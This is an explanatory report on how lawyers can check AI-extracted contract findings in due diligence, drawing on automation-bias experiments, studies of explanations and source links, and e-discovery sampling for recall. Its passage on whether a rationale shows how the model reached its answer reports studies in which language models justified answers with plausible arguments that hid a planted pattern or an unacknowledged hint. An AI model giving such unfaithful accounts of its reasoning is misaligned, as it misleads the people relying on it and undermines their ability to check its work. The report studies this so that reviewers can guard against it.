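|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 90.9% | 88% | 99% |
| AI was wrong | 9.1% | 77% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, the clinicians did about ten points worse with it than on their own. In 132 readings, a clinician who had made the correct diagnosis alone switched to a wrong one after seeing the AI's wrong answer. These cases made up 45.5% of all mistakes in the round with AI, though a few of the switches may be chance, since people don't always read the same scan the same way twice. The researchers had told the clinicians how accurate the AI was, shown them examples of its errors and warned them not to depend on it completely. All 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them. So a reviewer's belief that they checked carefully isn't good evidence that the check worked.

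The effect was much larger in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI system. The first ten were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by level of experience:

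| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

It isn't obvious why these radiologists did so much worse than the knee clinicians. The knee clinicians saw a confidence score next to each diagnosis and had only four answers to choose from. The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, and in that respect they were more like a lawyer 200 rows into a good AI table.

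Both experiments mix different kinds of wrong advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) looked at false alarms, which correspond to the 11 false flags in our example. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI, and in half of the scans the AI had marked at least one aneurysm that wasn't there. The inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of those scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% with it. The AI did not sway the very experienced readers. Nine readers is a small sample, but if lawyers behave similarly, a junior who reads the table will leave most of the false flags in, and a partner might remove some of them.

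Doctors can also trust an AI too little. When professional radiologists in another experiment received AI predictions, their performance did not improve on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, recognises that doctors can trust an AI too much or too little. It notes that recent studies cast doubt on the common premise that a human reader and an AI will catch each other's mistakes. The argument for brief review assumes that the human will catch the AI's mistakes.

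### Language models and extracted data

The imaging systems in these studies mostly gave a category or marked a spot on a scan. More recent experiments are closer to contract review because the AI writes an answer or extracts data from a document.

Patel reports in the newsletter *AI-Rx* that researchers tested physicians on six diagnostic cases and let them consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Half of the physicians received error-free suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, although the physicians had AI-literacy training and could reject any suggestion. (Patel puts the reduction at 14 points, which may be an adjusted estimate.) If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases fell by about 23 points.

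The experiment by Beck and colleagues most closely resembles due diligence. On each screen, participants saw a table of greenhouse gas emissions from a company report and a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and were asked whether this was correct. ("Scope" is an accounting category for emissions.) The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves, so they knew which were wrong and how.

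Participants caught 82% of misspelled figures, such as those with two digits swapped, and about 77% of figures that were in the table but belonged to another year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke a rule on what counts as a valid answer, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

In contract review, the AI may similarly misstate a liability cap, take a clause from the customer's other contract, or report a termination right correctly but overlook the definition that makes it irrelevant. The 31% suggests that people often miss the last kind of error even with the source open. In a brief review they would do worse on the other two as well, because someone who sees only the AI's sentence can't know whether its figure came from the right column.

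The participants were online workers paid £1.95 for the task. Lawyers should do better, at least on the rules, because they learn early in their training to look for definitions. But they also have to check far more rows, and their documents are much longer than a one-page table.

None of these percentages carries over directly to contract review. A knee clinician reads a scan in 10 to 15 seconds, whereas a lawyer may need several minutes with a contract and so has more reason to skip the check. But a clause is easier to verify than a shadow on a mammogram, because a lawyer who has the right page open can often settle the matter. The experiments also contain far more errors than a typical table of findings. Dratsch's radiologists received wrong suggestions in 30% of the later cases, and Beck's participants in four of the last seven. We don't know in which direction this skews the results.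 Frequent errors should make people suspicious, but they also give people more chances to be misled.

The direction of these findings seems likely to carry over to legal due diligence. People who check an AI's work catch some of its errors but accept others that they would have avoided alone, and less experienced people accept more of them. This is a concern for law firms, which usually give the first check to junior lawyers.

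### What training, warnings and other measures change

There is more advice on how to make reviewers careful than evidence that it works. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, which surveys earlier reviews, notes that those reviews mostly recommend remedies and do not assess how well they work.

Training is the most common recommendation, but a briefing on the tool's weaknesses doesn't solve the problem. The knee clinicians and the physicians who used ChatGPT had both received some training, and wrong advice still misled them. Both studies apparently trained all of their participants, so they don't show how much worse untrained people would have done.

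A law firm that opens a training session with a few examples of AI errors may not make its lawyers better at reviewing AI output. John and colleagues surveyed 380 law students in India and asked how often they checked AI citations by hand. Students who had come across several fabricated citations rated themselves at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had seen none. But students who check more often also find more fabrications, so the checking may have come first. Beck and colleagues directly tested the effect of seeing errors by giving half of their participants three wrong answers at the start and the other half three correct ones. This made no meaningful difference to how well either group did afterwards.

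Warnings have a poor record too. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a study of chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after the researchers had told them the system was unreliable. In law, Williams points to *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in Mississippi. The law firm had a written policy requiring lawyers to independently verify AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed documents with made-up material.

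Lawyers are personally responsible for their work in a way that participants in an experiment are not, which might make them more careful reviewers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect how strong automation bias is. Dratsch also suggested, in an article by RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that people who feel accountable for their decisions may be less prone to it, but his study didn't test this. Beck and colleagues tested a financial incentive, a bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants, and found no meaningful effect. A possible negligence claim is a much stronger incentive, but it is remote, and it doesn't help a reviewer who believes the table is right.

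Who does the review may matter more. In the same experiment, people with a negative view of AI and automation were more accurate than those who liked it, because they let fewer errors through. The sceptics also rejected more correct answers. For a firm, that is a small drawback, provided the sceptic has to open the contract before deleting a flag.

How much work it takes to report an error also matters. Beck's team required some participants to type in the correct value whenever they marked an answer as wrong, and those participants flagged fewer answers. They also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A contract tool could let the lawyer mark a row as doubtful with one click and leave the correction for later. Lawyers would then probably raise more false alarms, which a colleague can clear up, but accept fewer errors.

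The measure with the best experimental support is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews this research and counts the measure among the "cognitive forcing functions" that reduce over-reliance. A reviewer who has already written "consent required" will at least notice when the AI's answer differs.

But people can still abandon their first view. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of radiography, participants made a diagnosis, saw the AI's feedback and could then change their minds. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study with a similar sequence, trainee radiologists gave their reasons for changing their answers. Sometimes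 the AI had, as intended, drawn their attention to something they had missed. But when a trainee changed only how confident they were, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

In contract review, a lawyer who forms a view of every contract before looking at the AI's answers has done a full re-review. In a lighter version of this measure, the lawyer could list the contracts that ought to contain a change-of-control clause before opening the AI's table. The list might include the bank loans, the executives' employment agreements and the ten largest customer contracts. The lawyer would then open any listed contract that the AI left blank. This takes minutes and turns the finance lawyer's hunch about the missing loan clause into a routine step. It goes modestly beyond what the experiments tested, so the benefit is a guess, and it wouldn't help find clauses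 that nobody would expect.

These measures work, if at all, by getting people to look more closely at the evidence. *Check the box!*, an experiment in which people selected job applicants with help from an AI, found that the quality of their decisions depended on how intensively they verified the information. In a brief review, even an alert lawyer has little to verify.

### Whether the time is better spent on judgment

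The third claim in favour of brief review is probably the strongest. In Foley & Lardner's example, perhaps 50 of 500 findings mattered to the deal. Picking them out requires knowing why the buyer wants the company, which a reviewer can't learn by checking quotations. Evidence from medicine offers some support, since the radiologists who gained nothing on average from AI predictions did improve when they received contextual information that the AI lacked. A partner who knows that the buyer plans to close the target's German plant has similar information, and can use it to correct the AI's risk ratings without opening a contract.

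This judgment depends on accurate findings. If the AI reports the $5 million liability cap from the previous section but omits its exception for breaches of confidentiality, the partner may spend an hour using the wrong terms to decide whether the cap is acceptable and how to raise it with the seller. The partner could have found the exception by reading the clause itself, which would have taken about two minutes.

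The claim also assumes that the time saved goes into judgment. The knee clinicians took 14.0 seconds per scan without AI and 9.4 seconds with it, but nearly all of the saving came from the less experienced groups. The nine experts took about as long with AI (8.4 seconds) as without it (8.8), and their accuracy still rose from 96.5% to 98.2%. In a law firm, the saved hours might go to harder questions, a lower fee, or the next deal. A firm that defends a brief review by saying it frees lawyers for better work should be able to point to that work in the file.

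## What explanations and source links add

The partner weighing that $5 million cap could read the clause in two minutes if they knew where it was. A source link takes them to it, and many tools also write a sentence or two on why the answer is right. Both are meant to make checking easy enough that lawyers do it. In experiments, links to the evidence mostly helped people catch errors, but written explanations often led people to accept the answer whether or not it was right.

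### What a reviewer can learn from each kind of explanation

Explainability is the information a system gives that lets a person see what an output is based on and test it. The term covers several kinds of information, which are useful for different purposes.

| What the tool shows | What the reviewer can learn | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A verbatim passage with its page | Where the contract says this | The passage may be incomplete, superseded or from another contract |
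| A written rationale | Why the answer might be right | A fluent argument can make a wrong answer convincing |
| A label such as "exact" or "inferred" | Whether the model copied the answer or worked it out | The model may have copied the wrong text |
| A confidence score | Which findings to check first | Models are often confident when they are wrong |
| An account of the model's internal workings | What really produced the answer | A model can work as intended and still lack an amendment |
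| A log of what the software searched | Which files and pages the model received | The model can receive a page and still miss the clause on it |

LEXI, the Fraunhofer system, shows the first three. Its "inferred" label is a useful signal to slow down, for example when the model has calculated an expiry date from a start date and a three-year term. An answer labeled "exact" can still be incomplete, because a model that copies "$5 million" but omits the exception for breaches of confidentiality has still copied its answer from the contract. The model also generates the label itself, and Hübers and colleagues describe a separate check for quotations but none for the label.

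### How LEXI checks a quotation

LEXI's software looks for each quotation in the text it extracted from the cited file and highlights only those it finds. This check takes little computation and catches some serious errors. An invented sentence gets no highlight, and neither does a termination right that the model quotes from a customer's 2023 contract but attributes to the 2021 one, because the software searches only the cited contract.

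A missing highlight doesn't prove that the model invented anything. If the search requires an exact match, it would also fail when the model corrects a scanning error or rejoins a word split across two lines. Hübers and colleagues don't specify how close the match must be. A firm using such a tool should find out how often highlights go missing for harmless reasons, because lawyers who see many false alarms will stop paying attention to them.

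A highlight shows only that the quoted words are in the extracted text. Suppose the scanned page reads "$6 million" but text recognition turns this into "$5 million". The model quotes "$5 million", and the software finds it in the extracted text and highlights the line. A lawyer who reads the highlighted line on the page will see the 6, but one who only checks that a highlight exists will miss it.

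The software also can't check whether the quoted words support the answer. Hübers and colleagues point to earlier work on questions about regulations, where a model given no source passages scored nearly as well on an automatic measure of answer quality as a system that retrieved them. The model without passages cited nothing and misstated obligations. A firm can therefore infer little about the quality of the sources from a good answer score, and should test the two separately.

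### A genuine quotation and a wrong conclusion

Suppose an investor wants to buy 40% of a software company. Clause 18.2 of the company's largest customer contract, on page 31, lets the customer terminate after a "Change of Control". Page 3 defines this as the acquisition of more than 50% of the company's shares.

The AI quotes both passages, reports that the right arises above 50%, and labels the answer "inferred" because it had to combine them. Its rationale correctly explains how the definition limits the clause. The software finds and highlights both quotations. A lawyer opens both pages, confirms that everything matches, notes that a 40% purchase stays below the threshold, and marks the item complete.

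But in 2023 the company and the customer signed a two-page letter that replaced "50%" in the definition with "30%". The seller uploaded the letter to a folder of general correspondence. The purchase will give the customer the right to terminate after all.

That row accurately described the contract the model had read. A longer rationale or a second quotation from the same file wouldn't have helped, and a high confidence score would have made things worse. The lawyer needed to know what the model hadn't searched. A note such as "based on one document, no amendments searched" would have been enough to raise the question of whether the contract had been amended. Until tools can match amendments to contracts, which LEXI can't yet do, a lawyer can search the whole data room for the customer's name before marking an important item as complete. In this case, that search would probably have turned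 up the letter.

### Whether sources and explanations help people catch errors

Bansal and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered every question and was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three web pages, some with both and some with neither.

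| What came with the AI's answer | People who were right when the AI was right | People who were right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, but adding an explanation to them removed most of the benefit when the AI was wrong. This is awkward for designers of contract tools, who usually aim to show both, although the combination worked best when the AI was right.

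Sources also help only if people open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Most of them still got the answer wrong, even though the pages were relevant and generally accurate. This may be partly because the links led to whole web pages without a highlighted passage.

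Explanations did help when they visibly contradicted themselves. In one case, the AI wrongly answered "yes" to the question about Brazil and then gave population figures that came to about half. When the AI was wrong, people were right 30.3% of the time if its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% if the explanation was consistent.

These percentages don't predict how well lawyers would do, since the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people could answer unaided. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that is closer to due diligence. In it, 162 people checked tables of information that an AI had extracted from three articles on wildlife conservation. About 30% of the entries were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked as most relevant,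 and the third saw an explanation written by an AI.

| What the group saw | Average time per entry | Correct entries accepted | Wrong entries caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 84% | 81% |
| AI's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 98% | 40% |

(The last two columns are approximate, because they are worked back from each group's overall accuracy and acceptance rate.)

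The group that saw the AI's explanation was the fastest but let through more than half of the errors. Its overall accuracy was still 80.8%, not significantly below the 85.7% of the group that had the full article, because most entries were correct and accepting nearly all of them gives a high score. A law firm that measured its reviewers by overall accuracy would miss how many errors they let through.

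This test made it hard for explanations to help. The researchers told the AI to justify every entry, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer. The participants were also members of the public with no stake in the data. But a contract tool's rationale is usually a justification too, written by the same model that gave the answer.

The three paragraphs probably worked well because the answering model hadn't chosen them. The search ranked paragraphs by how well their words matched the entry, so a wrong entry often came with text that didn't support it. In LEXI, the model selects its own quotations. A tool could show the model's quotation next to the results of an independent search of the same contract, so the lawyer can see whether they agree.

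People did better with the full article than with the AI's explanation when the entry was a list or summary. Similarly, three paragraphs might be enough to check a governing-law clause, but a lawyer checking a summary of every exception to a liability cap should open the contract.

Explanations that stick closely to the evidence seem to be safer. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which some explanations picked out relevant parts of the evidence and showed how they led to the verdict. People accepted no more wrong verdicts with these explanations than with none. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which summarises the same experiment, 64% of participants opened both available passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. They checked the evidence far more often than participants in the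 experiment by Kim and colleagues, perhaps because a short passage takes less effort to read than a web page.

### Confidence scores and disclaimers

If a tool could mark the findings most likely to be wrong, lawyers could spend their time on those. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested this and two other ways of making people more careful. Its 400 participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, always with an explanation, and could change their answers. The results below are for LSAT questions on which the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

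| What the researchers changed | Followed correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 44% |
| Added a reminder to verify the answer | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighted uncertain words | 52% | 62% |
| Left the answer for the reader to work out | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting uncertain words made people more sceptical of all advice, good and bad. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, and it didn't do so for the bean jars. Bo and colleagues suspect that its effect would fade with long use, as people learn to ignore a warning that never changes. A lawyer who sees the same reminder on 1,000 rows would probably start ignoring it within a few hours.

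The highlighting also measured how probable each word was, which is slightly different from whether the output is correct. It coloured a word red if the model had given it a probability below about 37%. A model may split its probability between "may terminate" and "can terminate", where the choice doesn't matter, and still give a high probability to the wrong notice period.

A single score for the whole answer avoids that problem, but if ten findings all score 90%, the lawyer still can't tell which one is wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, describe earlier work in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's reliability without improving their decisions. But *PaperTrail* (2026) cites a lab study in which uncertainty cues reduced over-reliance and another in which highlighting helped people catch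 errors. On this evidence, it is reasonable to use scores to decide what to check first, but not to decide what to leave unchecked.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

There is good evidence that written explanations do more than persuade. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered LSAT questions with an AI's help. When they saw only its answer, they recovered from 27.5% of its mistakes. When they also saw a written explanation from a language model, they recovered from 47.5%, and they agreed with its correct answers more often (89.2% instead of 62.5%). Showing the AI's estimated probabilities instead barely changed overall accuracy.

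Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) that explanations rarely improve joint decisions because they rarely let a person verify the answer. This may explain why explanations helped here and not with Theta's trivia. An LSAT question is an exception because everything needed to solve it is on the page. If the AI argues that option C follows from the second sentence, the reader can check it. With trivia, someone who doesn't know Brazil's population can't test an explanation that misstates it.

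Whether an explanation helps also depends on how much effort it takes to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI's help and found that explanations could reduce over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. Following a line through a maze is much less work than finding the way out. If the explanation takes as much effort as the task, people tend to skip it and accept the answer.

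When people can't check an answer, an explanation can do little except persuade them. Palod and colleagues gave people exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that most of them couldn't solve. People who saw only the AI's solution accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers. The rate was 58.0% with an argument for the answer, and 46.9% with arguments for and against it. Each group had only 25 people, so the differences may be due to chance, but asking a tool for the best case against its own finding takes little effort and is worth trying.

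An explanation also does little to help someone who can already judge the answer. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students judged solutions to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the AI's justification.

In contract review, a highlighted clause passes this test easily, because reading a paragraph is much less work than reading 40 pages. A rationale passes if it includes another place for the lawyer to look, as in "Clause 18.2 applies only above 50%, see the definition on page 3". Lawyers should be suspicious of a rationale that gives them nothing to check, such as "The agreement contains customary termination provisions". A firm could require a separate page link for each factual statement in a rationale.

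Better models may not make explanations more useful for catching errors. Zhu and colleagues compared seven models on mathematics and factual questions, using other AI models as judges. The more accurate models tended to write explanations that were less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to spot. Rewording the explanations didn't help, but adding outside information did, such as the results of a fact-check or a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem. If contract tools follow the same pattern, they will make fewer mistakes as they improve, but their explanations for the remaining mistakes will be more convincing.

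### Whether a rationale shows how the model reached its answer

People tend to read a model's explanation as a report of what the model did. Kim and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had used ChatGPT to answer questions, and nine thought its responses described at least somewhat faithfully how it had reached its answers. Three participants who knew more about language models firmly disagreed. One said that ChatGPT had learned to produce text that looks like an explanation because people find that useful.

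The sceptics have good evidence. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and justified it with plausible arguments that didn't mention the pattern. Chen and colleagues later found that models that write out their reasoning before answering often didn't acknowledge using a hint that the researchers had added to the question.

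Readers can't easily tell a faithful account from an invented one. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 56.5% of the reasoning traces, which are the text the model produced on the way to its answer, and for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards.

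LEXI's explanations for long contracts are also open to doubt. LEXI reads these contracts in parts, so the explanation the lawyer sees presumably comes from a final step that reconciled the answers without reading the whole contract.

To find out what really produced an answer, a researcher would have to examine the model's internal computations. A law firm that uses a commercial model over the internet normally can't see them, and couldn't interpret them if it could.

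How the model reached its answer matters less for a single positive finding, such as a customer's right to terminate, because the lawyer can check the contract. It matters much more when a rationale claims that the model did some work. If a junior lawyer writes "I read all the schedules and found nothing", a partner can ask which schedules and in what order. A model may write the same sentence simply because such sentences usually follow "not found".

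### Explaining "not found"

A tool can support a finding that a contract has a change-of-control clause by quoting one passage, but it would have to show every page to support a finding that the contract has none. Neither a quotation nor a rationale can do that. *From Process to Evidence* raises this problem about omissions in general.

The experiments don't help much here either. Irons and colleagues used only questions that all three articles answered, so their participants never had to judge a "not found" answer. They mention an earlier study in which people who worked from retrieved passages were faster but missed more key information than people who had the full text.

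A tool can still make a negative finding easier to check by logging what it searched. For each "not found", the log could record which file and version the software opened, which pages yielded readable text, what document type it assigned, and the exact question it sent to the model. It could also list any schedules or side letters mentioned in the contract but missing from the data room. The software should write this log itself as it works, because asking the model afterwards whether it read everything will only produce another rationale.

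Such a log would expose several of the failures described in earlier sections. If text recognition turned page 31 into gibberish, the log would show that the software had no readable text for that page. If LEXI filed a supply agreement under the wrong type, the log would show that nobody had asked about change of control. The lawyer's screen needs separate labels for "searched all 40 pages", "could not read page 31" and "question not asked", because each calls for a different response. Hübers and colleagues describe no search log for LEXI, though its software already handles most of this information.

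The log can't reveal when the model received a clause but misread it. To expose these errors, the tool could show the two or three paragraphs in the contract that come closest to the clause in question, even though the model concluded that none of them qualifies. If the model returned "not found" for change of control and the closest paragraph read "any transfer of a controlling interest in the Supplier shall be deemed an assignment requiring consent", a lawyer would see the mistake in seconds.

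In the data room from the first section, the AI left 944 contracts unflagged, five of which contained a clause it had missed. If the nearest passages included the missed clause in four of those five contracts, and the lawyer recognised three of the four, recall would rise from 90% to 96%. At the 33 seconds per entry that Irons's participants needed, reading the passages for all 944 contracts would take just under nine hours. Contract language is denser than a magazine article, so the passages might take two minutes each, or more than thirty hours in total, which is still far less time than reading the contracts would take.

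These figures are guesses, and there are reasons to expect less. A keyword search for "change of control" might miss the paragraph about a controlling interest. A search that compares meanings would do better, but oddly worded clauses are hard for any software, so the search may fail on the same contracts as the model. The lawyer would also have to read 939 sets of irrelevant paragraphs to find the five that matter, with the attention problems described in the previous section. It may make more sense to show nearest passages only for contracts where a missed clause would be expensive.

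No search can find a side letter that the seller never uploaded, so the buyer has to ask. Fasken, a Canadian law firm, says the buyer should expect "explainability" in reply, meaning that the seller can name the person, document or other source behind each answer. Sellers now also use AI to draft some of these answers, and Fasken mentions an investor who withdrew from a sale after receiving answers that were obviously AI-written. A buyer who asks whether any side letters exist should also ask who checked and where they looked.

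## Testing what the AI passed over and dividing review by risk

A search log can't show how often the AI read a page and missed a clause on it. To find out, somebody has to read contracts in which the AI found nothing. Our imaginary data room has 944 of these, with five missed change-of-control clauses among them, and reading them all would nearly be a full re-review. Litigators faced the same problem about fifteen years ago, with millions of emails instead of a thousand contracts, and dealt with it by reading a random sample.

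### How litigators check what their software discarded

In a lawsuit, each side must give the other the documents relevant to the case. English lawyers call this disclosure and American lawyers call it discovery, or e-discovery when the documents are electronic. Large companies have far more emails than anyone can read, so lawyers use software to sort them. In technology-assisted review, lawyers mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software learns from those decisions and ranks the rest by likely relevance. Nobody opens most of the documents ranked at the bottom.

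Many lawyers distrusted this because they assumed that a person reading every document would do better. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) tested that assumption with data from a 2009 text-search exercise sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Two teams using software got better results than law students and professional document reviewers would have got by reading the whole collection. The human figure is a statistical estimate, since those reviewers didn't read every document. One of the two teams came from Cormack's university.

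Grossman and Cormack also describe an earlier study of how often human assessors agree. Of the documents that at least one of two assessors called relevant, only 42% to 49% were called relevant by both. Lawyers should agree more often about change-of-control clauses, because "relevant" is a much vaguer test.

A court approved the method soon afterwards. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al*, Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck (2012) had to decide how an advertising group accused of sex discrimination should search about three million electronic documents. Both sides accepted the software but disagreed about how to use it. The defendant wanted to review and hand over only the 40,000 top-ranked documents, at $5 each. Peck refused to fix a cut-off before anyone had seen the statistics, because the remaining documents might include a great many relevant ones.

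Under the procedure Peck accepted, the defendant's lawyers would train the software in seven rounds, reading at least 500 documents in each. They would then read a random sample of 2,399 discarded documents to check that none was highly relevant. The plaintiffs could see every non-privileged document the lawyers had read, and Peck was prepared to order more rounds if the software still produced strange results. He told the parties that "it's not going to be perfect", and that the aim was to do significantly better than the alternatives for much less money. A district judge upheld his orders that April, as *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding* reports.

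People kept using the number 2,399 long after that. A sample of this size estimates a percentage to within two points, with 95% confidence, and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on it in e-discovery. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) complains that vendors who advertise a "margin of error of ±2%" usually just mean that they took a random sample of about 2,400. The number is useless for a due diligence team because it is more than twice the size of our whole data room.

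Litigators also use the term "elusion" for the share of relevant documents among those that nobody reviewed. In our example it is 5 in 944, or about 0.5%. Elusion can be this low even when the AI misses a large share of the relevant documents. If the data room had contained only ten change-of-control clauses and the AI had found five of them, elusion would still be about 0.5%, but recall would be 50%. A client who hears that "99.5% of the unflagged contracts were clean" therefore also needs to know how many clauses there were to find.

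To estimate recall, the lawyers scale up the misses in their sample to all the unflagged contracts and compare the result with the clauses they have already confirmed:

estimated recall = confirmed clauses ÷ (confirmed clauses + estimated misses)

### Whether the method fits generative AI

This calculation does not depend on how the software works. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* points out that recall and precision can be measured the same way for keyword searches, trained software and human readers. According to *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), lawyers in e-discovery now use stratified sampling on generative AI output, sorting the documents into groups and sampling each group before they decide what to hand over. This is a passing remark in an article about keyboards and dictation, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is or how well lawyers do it.

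Williams accepts these statistics for e-discovery but argues in *From Process to Evidence* that they don't apply to AI-written documents, because a judgment about one such document doesn't carry over to others.

This is right about a narrative summary but wrong about a table of findings, even if the same model wrote both. Suppose the lawyers have the model answer one question about each of the 1,000 contracts: does the contract give the other party rights if the company changes owner? Each answer is either right or wrong, so the error rate in a random sample is evidence about the model's answers for the contracts the lawyers didn't read.

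A sample is evidence only about the run it was drawn from. If the firm rewords the question, the vendor updates the model, or the seller uploads another 80 contracts in the third week, the old sample doesn't cover the new answers. If the lawyers use a sample to improve the question, they need to draw a new one to test whether the improved question works.

Suppose the firm asks the AI for two pages on the main risks in the target's customer contracts. A lawyer can check a random sample of the sentences to estimate how many are wrong, but this won't reveal risks the AI left out. There is also no agreed list of risks to compare the summary against, because two good lawyers might choose different ones. The firm could convert part of the summary into fixed questions, such as whether each contract caps the supplier's liability, and test the answers. Someone who knows the contracts still has to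 judge whether the summary puts the right risks first.

Due diligence is harder to sample than litigation in one respect. *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022) estimates the probability that the relevant documents a search missed contain a topic that the found documents don't, and this probability depends mainly on recall. In litigation, a missed email often matters little because another email contains the same information. But a customer's right to terminate usually appears only in that customer's contract, so finding 45 other change-of-control clauses doesn't make up for missing it.

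### What a sample of the 944 contracts can find

The table below shows how likely a random sample of the unflagged contracts is to include a missed clause. The hours are based on an assumed 30 minutes for a lawyer to read each contract.

| Contracts read | Chance of including at least one of the five misses | Chance of including one particular contract | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43% | 11% | 50 |
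| 300 | 85% | 32% | 150 |
| 425 | 95% | 45% | 213 |

The second column is based on the chance that a sample leaves out all five contracts with a missed clause. A sample of 300 has a 644/944 chance of leaving out the first, then a 643/943 chance of also leaving out the second, and so on. Multiplying the five fractions gives 15%, so there is an 85% chance that the sample includes at least one of the five.

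A buyer who is worried about its largest customer should look at the third column instead. If the AI missed the clause in that customer's contract, a sample of 300 has less than a one-in-three chance of including the contract. Even after 213 hours of reading, the chance of having reviewed it is still slightly below half.

These figures also depend on the lawyer recognising every clause in the sample. If the lawyer notices only 80% of them, the chance of finding a miss in a sample of 300 falls from 85% to about 77%. A lawyer who knows that the AI found nothing in these contracts may also read them less carefully. The firm can avoid this by mixing in some flagged contracts and hiding the AI's answers. The lawyer may then also find contracts in which the AI reported one clause but missed another, which a sample of unflagged contracts cannot include.

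If the lawyers read 300 contracts and find no misses, estimated recall is 100%, which is too optimistic. The rule of three gives a quick upper limit on the number of misses. If a random sample of n items contains no errors, the error rate in the whole set is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 300 contracts that is 1%, so the 944 could still contain about nine misses. The rule slightly overstates the limit here because the lawyers have read almost a third of the set. An exact calculation gives seven, since a sample of 300 would contain no misses 6.8% of the time if there were seven in the set and 4.6% of the time if there were eight. With 45 confirmed clauses and up to seven misses, the firm can say that recall is probably at least 87%.

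If the lawyers find one miss in the 300, the best estimate is about three in the whole set, which puts recall at 93%. But there could be as many as 12, which would put recall at 79%. True recall in our example is 90%. A firm that reported only the 93% would claim more precision than it has.

Webber (2012) points out in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that reporting only a single estimate gives people who evaluate their own work a perverse incentive to take smaller samples. A firm that reads 20 of the 944 contracts has a 90% chance of finding no missed clauses, and could then report an estimated recall of 100%. Yet a clean sample of 20 is compatible with about 130 missed clauses. A due diligence report that mentions a sample should therefore give its size and the range of results consistent with it.

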